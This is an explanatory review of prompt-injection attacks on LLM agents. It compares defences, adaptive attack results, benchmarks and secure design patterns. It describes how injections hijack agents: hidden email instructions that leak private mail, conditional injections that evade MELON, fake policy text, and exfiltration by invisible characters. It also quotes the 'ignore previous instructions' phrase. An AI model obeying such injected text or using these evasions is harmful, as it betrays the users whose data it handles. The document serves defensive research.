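loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)) ] )

where p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under the original model, β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. StruQ only teaches the model to produce good answers. This loss also rewards it for moving away from bad ones.

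Optimised attacks succeeded in 89% and 97% of cases on two undefended models. Against SecAlign, they succeeded less than a quarter as often as against StruQ. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) confirmed that SecAlign resists nearly all injections computed with GCG, but broke it with another method. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that both defences reduced utility, contrary to the original claims.

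Meta SecAlign adapts the method to agents. In tests by He and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it cut the average success rate of static attacks from 13.5% to 0.8%. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 40.2% to 29.9%.

### Detectors and hidden checks

Developers can also check what the agent reads without changing its model. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that label incoming text as safe or as an injection. When either one flags a tool result, the surrounding code discards the whole result.

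DataSentinel tests untrusted text on another model. It gives that model a task with a known answer, such as repeating a secret word, and appends the text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it from the task.

MELON runs the assistant a second time with the owner's request hidden. If the assistant tries to forward the bank letters in both runs, the tool call probably came from the email rather than from the owner, so MELON blocks it. It can also block legitimate actions. If the owner has told the assistant to do whatever her sister's email asks, that email may produce the same call in both runs.

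He et al. compared these defences on Qwen3-4B, using five static attacks from outside their own training. They averaged attack success and utility under attack over 420 test cases per attack, and measured utility without an attack on 97 tasks.

| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
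| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |

PromptGuard's results varied widely by attack. It stopped every attempt with two of the attacks, including the old "ignore previous instructions" kind, but an attack that imitated the agent's own tools succeeded in 31% of attempts. MELON did much better on average, but its second run made the agent take two to three and a half times as long.

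OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that input classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks. Its example is a 2025 email that looked like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring and asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the email worked on ChatGPT half the time. To catch such an email, a classifier has to detect a lie, often without knowing whether the user has a restructuring under way.

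### Does a larger collection of attacks make a better defence?

In adversarial training, developers run an automated attacker against their agent and train the agent to resist the injections that work. They can then repeat the process on the new version. A better attacker will presumably produce a better defence.

He and colleagues tested this assumption in November 2026 by comparing PISmith with RL-Hammer. Each attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of them and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, and attacked both copies with ChatInject, TAP and a genetic search. The best attack against each copy hijacked the one trained on PISmith's injections in 47.5% of test cases, but the one trained on RL-Hammer's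 in only 27.5%.

Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that this is 19 cases against 11, out of 40. The researchers also chose those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them, so the percentages don't describe agents in general.

They repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent learns to copy recorded good behaviour:

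| Model and training | Hijacked after PISmith | Hijacked after RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four setups, but in two of these the difference was only one or two cases and could easily be chance. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weaker evidence that it tends to produce a worse one.

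### Rewarding new strategies

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to mode collapse, in which both attackers tend to keep rewording one successful strategy. An attacker might, for example, write thousands of injections and claim in each that the user's task is already finished.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, tries to measure variety in strategy rather than in wording. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. Another program turns the descriptions into vectors, the columns of a matrix X, and looks for 32 basic strategies, the columns of D, that can be combined to reproduce them:

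minimise ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The matrix Γ records how much of each strategy a description needs. The second term penalises using many strategies at once, and α sets the size of the penalty.

A language model then rates how well the known strategies explain a new injection. If E is that rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a successful injection earns an extra reward of 1 − E, and a failed one earns nothing extra. A reworded version of an old trick might score 0.9 and earn 0.1, while a new trick that scores 0.1 would earn 0.9. PIPETTE updates the list of strategies every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker gains little extra reward by returning to them.

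The same score gives some support to the mode-collapse explanation. On Qwen3-4B, the score for how well RL-Hammer's collected strategies explained unseen ChatInject attacks levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the early steps, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. However, nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human ratings.

PIPETTE's attacker succeeded on 70.54% of the practice tasks, slightly more than PISmith. In a repeat of the first experiment, the PIPETTE attacker's injections hijacked the trained Qwen3-4B in at most 8 of the 40 cases.

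### Why refusing is not enough

A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, because the request itself is harmful. In an indirect injection, the owner's request is legitimate, and the information she needs may be in the same email as the injection. If the assistant stops whenever it detects something suspicious, the thief doesn't get the bank letters, but anyone can block her summary by sending her an injection. The assistant has to ignore the injection, use the rest of the email and finish the task.

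Training a model to resist injection can easily make it fail ordinary tasks or refuse harmless requests. After supervised training on injections from PISmith or RL-Hammer, the Llama agent completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. Guo and colleagues included training exercises in which a harmless request looks forbidden and the model fails if it refuses. Without these exercises, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the average score on tests for unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

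Benchmarks can hide this drawback. Wang and colleagues found that many defences do well by suppressing what the agent reads, which works only if the user's request already contains everything the agent needs to decide what to do, and fails when, for example, the agent has to follow a configuration file. None of the eight defences they tested combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay.

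PIPETTE's basic reward for the defending agent is 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. Obeying the injection and giving up both score 0, so this reward alone doesn't show the agent which mistake it made. PIPETTE therefore adds two kinds of guidance.

First, they train the agent to make two checks before it acts: whether the latest tool result contains an instruction, and whether each planned tool call serves something the user asked for. Second, they score individual tokens. During training they know where the injection is, so they can compute how likely the agent would be to produce each token if told to ignore the injection, and how likely if told to obey it. The score is

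log( probability if told to ignore it / probability if told to obey it )

Suppose a token that begins a forwarding call has a probability of 0.01 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Its score is about −3.9, so training makes the token less likely. A token that belongs to the summary can keep a positive score even if the agent later makes a mistake.

With the checks and token scores added, PIPETTE reduced the average success of static attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 0.5%. The agent completed 57.9% of its tasks under attack and 65.0% without one, more than with any other defence in the first table of results. In a test with ChatInject alone, training on PIPETTE's injections with the basic reward cut attack success from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks and token scores lowered it further, to 1.4%, but improved utility more.

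Attackers who kept rewriting their injections did better. He and colleagues allowed up to about 250 attempts on each of the 40 weak spots and counted the share on which at least one attempt worked:

| Model | TAP, before and after PIPETTE | Genetic search, before and after PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 7.5% → 0% | 17.5% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% → 2.5% | 70.0% → 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0% → 5.0% | 92.5% → 10.0% |

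These are large improvements, but both searches used a small attacking model, with 4 billion parameters, that was given no instructions specific to PIPETTE. The researchers ran the cycle only once, so they didn't look for new weaknesses that the training might have introduced.

### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI uses a similar cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. Before settling on an injection, this model can try it in a simulator, see the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection. Outside attackers don't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an injected email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained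 a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

The same article, from December 2025, compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Its paper *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (March 2026) presents hierarchy training as a core part of safety for agents that read untrusted documents.

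OpenAI also reported that month that most attempts it knew of to make ChatGPT send private information to an attacker failed because of the model's safety training. It gave no rate, and it would be less likely to know about attacks that had succeeded unnoticed. In case an attacker does persuade the model, ChatGPT separately checks for information about to leave the conversation, and either asks the user for permission or blocks the transfer. OpenAI advises other developers to build in the limits they would place on a human employee in the agent's position.

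## Do those defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Suppose the mail assistant's developer tests a new filter on 1,000 known injections, and it stops 990. She has learned that the filter would stop about 99% of attackers who pick an injection at random from her collection. The thief won't pick at random, because he can try injections on his own subscription to the assistant until one gets past the filter.

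A fixed collection of attacks measures only resistance to known attacks, and developers often weaken the test further by training the defence on similar ones. This would matter less for a program that recognises cats, because future photographs will look much like past ones, but attackers look for inputs unlike those a defence was trained on. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of Attention Tracker, a detector that perfectly distinguished injections from harmless text on standard benchmarks. It missed 69% of the injections in another set of attacks, and all of them when the attackers adjusted only the separator, the text between the harmless data and the injection.

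Attackers can adapt to a defence in two ways. They can study it, for example by reading the paper on MELON and preparing for its second run, or they can try repeatedly and keep whatever works, even if they have never heard of MELON. Developers should assume that attackers know the defence, by Kerckhoffs's principle, and that they will keep trying, because a subscription is cheap. Researchers may call a test adaptive even when it includes only one of the two.

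### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, published attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

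The researchers attacked the defences using four methods: gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and people. Each method repeats a loop of proposing attacks, scoring them, selecting the best and updating whatever produces the next ones. The researchers chose the methods they expected to work best against each defence, and used gradients against only one defence.

For the reinforcement-learning attack, the researchers used a model without safety training and gave it the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. In each session, the model had five tries at a test case, and after each try it received the defended system's answer and a score. They ran 32 sessions per case and trained the attacking model on the results.

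The search allowed up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier injections using the agent's output and another model's score from 1 to 10. Unlike a yes or no, the score could show which failed injections had come closer to working.

More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could keep trying and see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each submission, but they did not know whether a defence was in place.

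The table gives some of the search results. An attack succeeds on a test case if at least one try makes the agent carry out the attacker's goal. The static attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Model | Static attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Meta SecAlign | 1% | 99% |
| Sandwiching | Meta SecAlign | 4% | 99% |
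| Meta SecAlign's training | Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| MELON, without knowledge of it | Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 76% |
| MELON, with knowledge of it | Llama 3.3 70B | – | 95% |

The 2% figure for Meta SecAlign comes from its developers; on the 80 cases, the rate was 5%. Spotlighting did so well against the static attack because the underlying model had already been trained to resist injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the static attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

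Knowing how MELON works clearly helped the attacker. Without that knowledge, the search found injections that happened to work only in the run with the user's real request. When given a description of MELON, it soon produced conditional injections, which tell the agent to do nothing unusual if it is only summarising a file.

Many of the successful injections looked reasonable. An attacker could get past sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, by presenting his own goal as a step that the request required. Attacks on models trained to keep instructions and data apart mostly imitated a system prompt. One injection that got past a detector read like a company policy on rescheduling meetings. A detector strict enough to stop it would probably also stop a lot of legitimate mail.

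Some of the defences made attacks harder. With PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 46 tries to find its first working injection, compared with 13 without a defence. But the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%.

GPT-5 Mini was the hardest model to attack. The search succeeded on 75% of cases without a defence and on 47% with spotlighting. That drop fits poorly with the paper's remark that defences based on prompting offered no improvement over the undefended model, but the researchers ran the search only once per case, and its results varied a lot between runs. The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who relied on that attack could have reported a perfect score for any defence.

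Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they tested each one on the benchmark its own developers had used, and the attacks differed. For example, an attack on StruQ only had to make the model print a set phrase. They also left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading untrusted text, because in most of the chosen cases an injection could not have changed the plan.

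### People against the search

People and the search both attacked 29 combinations of test case, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on each.

This comparison favours people because it matches up to 500 of them against a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. People also put more effort into some cases than others, and each attempt takes a person far longer than it takes a program.

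Even so, the result differs from what researchers expected from image classifiers, where a short program finds adversarial inputs better than any person can. Attacks on language models were more like the rest of computer security, in which people use automated tools but think of most new attacks themselves. Automated attackers have improved since 2025, so the gap may have narrowed.

Most submissions in the competition failed. In one challenge, on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON looks excellent by this measure, but it failed to keep every attacker out.

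### One attempt, ten or a hundred

The attack success rate on Claude Opus 4.5, which rose from 4.7% of test cases with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred, shows the same difference on a larger scale. If every attempt on every case had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate is slightly lower for ten attempts (33.6%) and far lower for a hundred.

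One explanation is that some cases were harder than others. If case i has its own chance pᵢ of success on each attempt, the expected success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all cases. Suppose the attacks never work on 37% of the cases and have a 7.5% chance per attempt on the other 63%. The expected rates are then 4.7%, 34% and 63%, which almost exactly match the measured rates.

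Correlation between attempts could produce a similar curve. An attacker who rewords one trick a hundred times has fewer than a hundred separate chances, because whatever stopped the first version will often stop the rest. (Learning from failures has the opposite effect, since it makes later attempts better than the first.) Three numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The attacks failed on 37% of cases. If those cases are truly safe, the developer could find out what they have in common and copy it, but if the attacker had run out of ideas, somebody with different ideas may succeed on them.

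Accounts of the test also differ. Narisetty and colleagues describe it as a coding test with Shade, an adaptive attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks and reports rates of up to 92% for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

### AgentDojo and a newer benchmark

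AgentDojo combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to produce 629 security test cases. Researchers can add their own attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did, but its built-in attacks are static, and existing defences soon beat them.

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark takes its attacks from public competitions. In one of these, which Gray Swan designed with British and American government institutes and several AI companies, competitors had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts, and some attempts against each model succeeded. For the benchmark, Gray Swan selects attacks that work on many models. The version in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which cover coding, using tools and operating a computer through its screen. In the benchmark, an attempt is one run of one of these ready-made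 attacks.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* give results from July, which can be set beside Anthropic's from September. The figures are the probability that at least one attempt succeeds:

| Model | July, 1 attempt | July, 15 attempts | September, 1 attempt | September, 15 attempts |
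|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 2.8% | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – |

In September, the best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% with 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

The rates for Opus 5 and Fable 5 more than doubled in two months. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark in that time, so a score on such a benchmark can go out of date quickly. Anthropic had also started including answers from the older models that take over when a safety classifier blocks a request, but it reports that these did not make the results worse.

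Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors had not attacked, because people tailor their attacks to the models they target. This makes the comparison fairer, but the figures therefore measure how well old attacks carry over to a new model. An attacker who practises on that model should do better.

### A stronger attacker, the same model

Anthropic also tests its models with Shade. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on the new ones without retraining it, making 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser tests, attackers wrote injections that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on later models, ten times per scenario. The table gives the share of successful attempts and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. The models had no extra protection against injection.

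| Test, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) |
| Computer use, Shade | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 2.09% (7 of 110) |

On the coding scenarios, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% because Gray Swan had trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The model had not changed, so the earlier figure would have been a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

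Anthropic can add probes, which inspect tool results for injections before the model acts on them. On Opus 5, the probes cut the stronger Shade's success rate per attempt from 90.93% to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded in all 40 scenarios. Such a safeguard helps a great deal against a single attempt but very little against an attacker who gets 200.

Fable 5.1's coding results mostly reflect the behaviour of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, a classifier that looks for cybersecurity misuse passed about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among those. This implies that roughly nine in ten attacks on Opus 4.8 worked. None worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although the classifier may have left it with attacks that were easier to resist.

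Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, because a real attacker doesn't know the exact deployment and risks detection with every attempt. This objection partly applies to the mail assistant. The thief can practise on his own account without alerting the owner, but he can't reproduce her mailbox or know what she will ask. His practice runs will be less useful than Shade's, and the company that runs the assistant might notice them.

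Results for computer use have improved considerably. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The same model resisted all attacks in a coding environment, so the success rate for one kind of work is a poor predictor of the rate for another.

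In the browser tests, no attack succeeded on Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 when Anthropic turned on auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's headline about a similar result in July, from 129 scenarios, overstates the result. The September attacks were developed on an older model, and nobody had refined them against auto mode. Even for attacks of this kind, zero successes in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%.

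Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. Fable 5.2 followed in November. Its classifiers block about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). More of its answers should therefore come from Fable 5.2 itself, so the earlier coding figures may not carry over. In OpenAI's GPT-6 generation, the trained attacker of Yin, Jin and colleagues succeeded in 47.3% of test cases on GPT-6 Luna, a less reassuring result than a fixed benchmark would give.

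### A prompt or a conversation

SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco tested 15 models from five companies with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single prompts and 24.7% of conversations succeeded. Against Claude Opus 4.6, 3.6% and 16.2% did. Conversations succeeded less often than single prompts against three Amazon models, including Nova Micro, where the rates were 30.9% and 64.9%. Most of these attacks seem to be jailbreaks, since the attacker talks to the model directly, so the rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's.

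Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, give an attacking model several rounds against an agent. The attacker can change its approach after each response, while the agent has no memory of earlier rounds. The attacker's first-turn success rate in the 21 scenarios is only 0–1%, so a single-turn test would make every agent look almost perfectly safe.

### Who decides whether an attack worked?

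Many tests use a language model to judge success, and an attacker that optimises for the judge's score may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. Nasr and colleagues had a similar problem with an automatic score when they attacked StruQ. Their attacking model got high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. These scores revealed little about the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

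*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a June 2026 study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, takes a similar precaution. It covers 7,826 harmful requests, with a second, independent judgement of every apparent success. The second judgement removes false successes but can't recover real ones that the first judge missed. Checks by ordinary code are more dependable but still need supervision. AgentDojo's checks gave some wrong results during the competition, and human judges had to settle the participants' appeals.

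Test settings can also mislead. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason first. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 more often produces text saying that it may be under evaluation than other recent Claude models do, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict from tests.

Changing settings one at a time can show which one is responsible for a result. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method of this kind, drawn from a study of 14 models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, also concluded from its own experiments on hijacked agents that evaluations need to be adaptive.

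### A checklist for a credible test

- State what the attacker wants, what he controls and how many tries he has. Give him a full description of the defence.
- Run the same attacks without the defence. If they fail there too, they can't show that the defence works.
- Let the attacker refine his attempts against the version and safeguards that users will actually have. Use more than one kind of attack, and include skilled people.
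- Define an attempt. Report the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success, for several numbers of tries.
- Report utility with and without an attack.
- Check what the agent did with ordinary code where possible, and have people read a sample of both successes and failures.
- Record which model produced each answer and with what settings.
- Add new attacks and repeat the test whenever the model or the defence changes.

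## Which system designs stop injected text from choosing an agent's actions?

Persistent attackers have got past most filters and trained models, so a developer can plan for an injection that fools her model. The damage then depends on how much the fooled model can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) says that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. This rule covers more than tool calls. A summary would break it by including a link that sends the owner's data to a stranger's server, or by misleading another agent later.

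Willison (2025), in a commentary that shares the paper's title, starts from much the same worst case as David C. does. OpenAI reasons similarly when it compares agents with human employees. Customers will deceive some customer-service staff, so a company's software limits the refunds that staff can give.

The paper describes six patterns that meet the requirement to different degrees. All of them restrict what the agent can be used for.

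### Choosing actions before reading

In the *action selector* pattern, the model receives the owner's request and picks from a list of actions that the developer wrote in advance. It never sees the results of those actions. If the owner says "show me what the plumber sent", the model picks the action for opening a contact's latest email, and ordinary code puts the email on her screen. The model never reads the thief's email, so the email can't influence it. But the assistant also can't summarise her mail or do anything else that depends on what an email says, and it can't do anything the developer didn't think of.

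A *plan-then-execute* agent commits to a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any tool results. The paper's example is the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to Doe's address. Text injected through a stranger's calendar invitation can't add a third call or change the address, but it can change the email's contents, because the model writes the message after reading the calendar.

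The mail assistant's plumber task shows the drawback of this approach. In its ordinary loop, the assistant searched the web only after finding that the emails gave the time as "after the first job". If its plan had contained only a mailbox search and a message to the neighbour, it would have had to pass on that vague answer.

Planned calls can also do harm if an attacker influences their details. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent has committed to finding and moving files, but an injection could still make it find private files and move them to a public network drive.

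### Reading without tools

The *map-reduce* pattern, named after a method for splitting a large computation among many machines, uses a separate model run for each piece of untrusted text. Suppose the owner wants this month's invoices sent to her accountant. The code gives each email to its own run of a model that has no tools and may answer only yes or no, then sends the emails marked yes. The thief can get his own email marked as an invoice, but he could also do that with a fake invoice. He can't affect the answers about the bank letters, because the runs that read them never see his email. The pattern doesn't suit tasks that require reading several emails together, such as working out what two people finally agreed.

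Map-reduce is a special case of the *dual-model* pattern, which Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary code, runs both models and keeps the untrusted text in named variables. If the owner asks for a summary of her latest email, the request proceeds as follows:

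1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and store it as VAR1.
3. The controller does so, without showing the email to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model.
5. The controller replaces the name VAR1 with the text of the email and runs the quarantined model.
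6. The controller stores the answer as VAR2 and tells the privileged model that the summary is ready.
7. The privileged model asks the controller to display "Your latest email, summarised:" followed by VAR2.
8. The controller fills in the summary, and the owner reads it.

If the email came from the thief, the quarantined model may follow his instructions in step 5, but it has no tool for sending the bank letters. He controls only the contents of VAR2, which the privileged model never receives.

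Willison allows the quarantined model to pass its output directly to the privileged model in only one case, when the controller can check that the output belongs to a fixed set of categories. Any other output remains untrusted no matter how many models process it, because a summary can still contain the injected instructions.

The owner still reads VAR2, however, and it might contain instructions to paste a block of scrambled text, which could be her own mail, into a website to get a funny picture. Willison called his proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. An injection can also put a false value in a variable. If the privileged model sends a message to whatever address the quarantined model found in an email, the thief can supply his own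 address.

### Writing the whole program first

In the *code-then-execute* pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives. The best-known version is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. For the plumber task, the program might be:

```
mails = search_mail("plumber")
time = quarantined_model("When is the plumber coming?", mails)
send_message("neighbour", "The plumber is coming: " + time)
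```

An email can't add a line to this program, but the thief can still set `time` to any value he likes. Programs can contain loops and conditions, so they can handle more tasks than a list of calls. The code that runs the program can also track where each value came from and check it against a policy before each tool call.

This is difficult because the model has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a description of every tool's output format before CaMeL agents worked reasonably well. Even then, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed on a benchmark of multi-step professional work by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

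The researchers also found that the protection can fail when one agent calls another. They asked an agent to send Julie a summary of some job applicants' details. It had to get the details from a database agent and pass the summary to a notification agent. All three agents ran CaMeL, without policies on data. The first agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as its user's words. An injection in the database therefore made the notification agent email the details to an outsider as well.

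Their remedy, like a parameterised query, puts the request in one slot and the data in another. The receiving agent's privileged model can't read the data slot, and the code that runs the program rejects any request whose wording depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, static attacks succeeded in 12.9% of test cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the remedy. None of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL.

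If a program has branches, untrusted data may decide which one runs. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of attacks that exploit this, and 89.5% of them succeeded against a plain dual-model design.

### Removing the request

The patterns so far mostly rely on the user's request being safe. *Context minimisation* is for requests that contain an injection themselves. Suppose a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount. The model first translates the message into a database query for current offers. The code then deletes the message from the context, and the model writes its answer from the query results alone.

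The mail assistant's owner might paste text from a website into her request without noticing an instruction hidden in it. With context minimisation, the assistant would turn the request into a mailbox search, then write its answer from the results without seeing the request again. The hidden instruction could still distort the search, and the emails found could contain other injections. The assistant would also miss anything in the request that the search left out, such as a wish for a short answer.

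| Pattern | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Injections in tool results | A bad choice from the list if the request contains an injection | Anything that requires reading the results |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool calls outside the plan | The contents of planned calls | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads |
| Map-reduce | One document affecting how the agent treats another | A wrong answer about the attacker's own document | Tasks that require reading documents together |
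| Dual model | Untrusted text reaching the model that calls tools | False values in the variables | Tasks in which that model has to understand the text |
| Code-then-execute | Tool calls outside the program | False values and the choice of branch | Tasks too unpredictable to program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The request's wording affecting the final answer | The first step, and injections in the results | Answers that depend on details of the request |

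### A mail assistant and a coding agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications, including an email and calendar assistant. Its user might ask it to tell her regular collaborators about a holiday, or to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. They expect a fixed plan to make this assistant only slightly less useful, since the content of emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. The plan does have to work without the assistant knowing in advance how many collaborators there are.

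Fixing an agent's plan in advance doesn't stop injected text from changing the content of the messages it sends. If the user replies to an attacker's email, an instruction hidden in that email could make the assistant look up more private information and encode it in the reply in invisible characters. The dual-model version has the same weakness, because the quarantined model can put any private data it received into its draft. A request to send whatever the sender wants is especially hard to protect, because it lets the sender choose the information.

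The assistant could ask the user to approve every message. This would stop many attacks, but even a careful user can't see invisible characters, and checking a message by voice on a smartwatch is harder. Skipping approval for messages to colleagues could still let attacks through, because the attacker may want to reach a colleague, for example to tell him to ignore a security alert.

Another case study is a coding agent that reads online documentation, installs packages and publishes changes to a program. Requiring human approval works poorly here too, because a hijacked agent can write code that needs a malicious package, which the developer may then install when the program fails to compile. Letting the agent read only trusted documentation is safer but makes it much less useful.

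In the safest design the paper considers, a quarantined model reads the documentation and returns only a formal description of the available functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters. The coding model therefore gets none of the documentation's explanations or examples. The researchers call it "unlikely" that an injection would survive this, but they had set out to make it impossible. Willison doubts that 30 characters is a safe limit. He made up a 29-character function name that reads as a command to delete files "for compliance".

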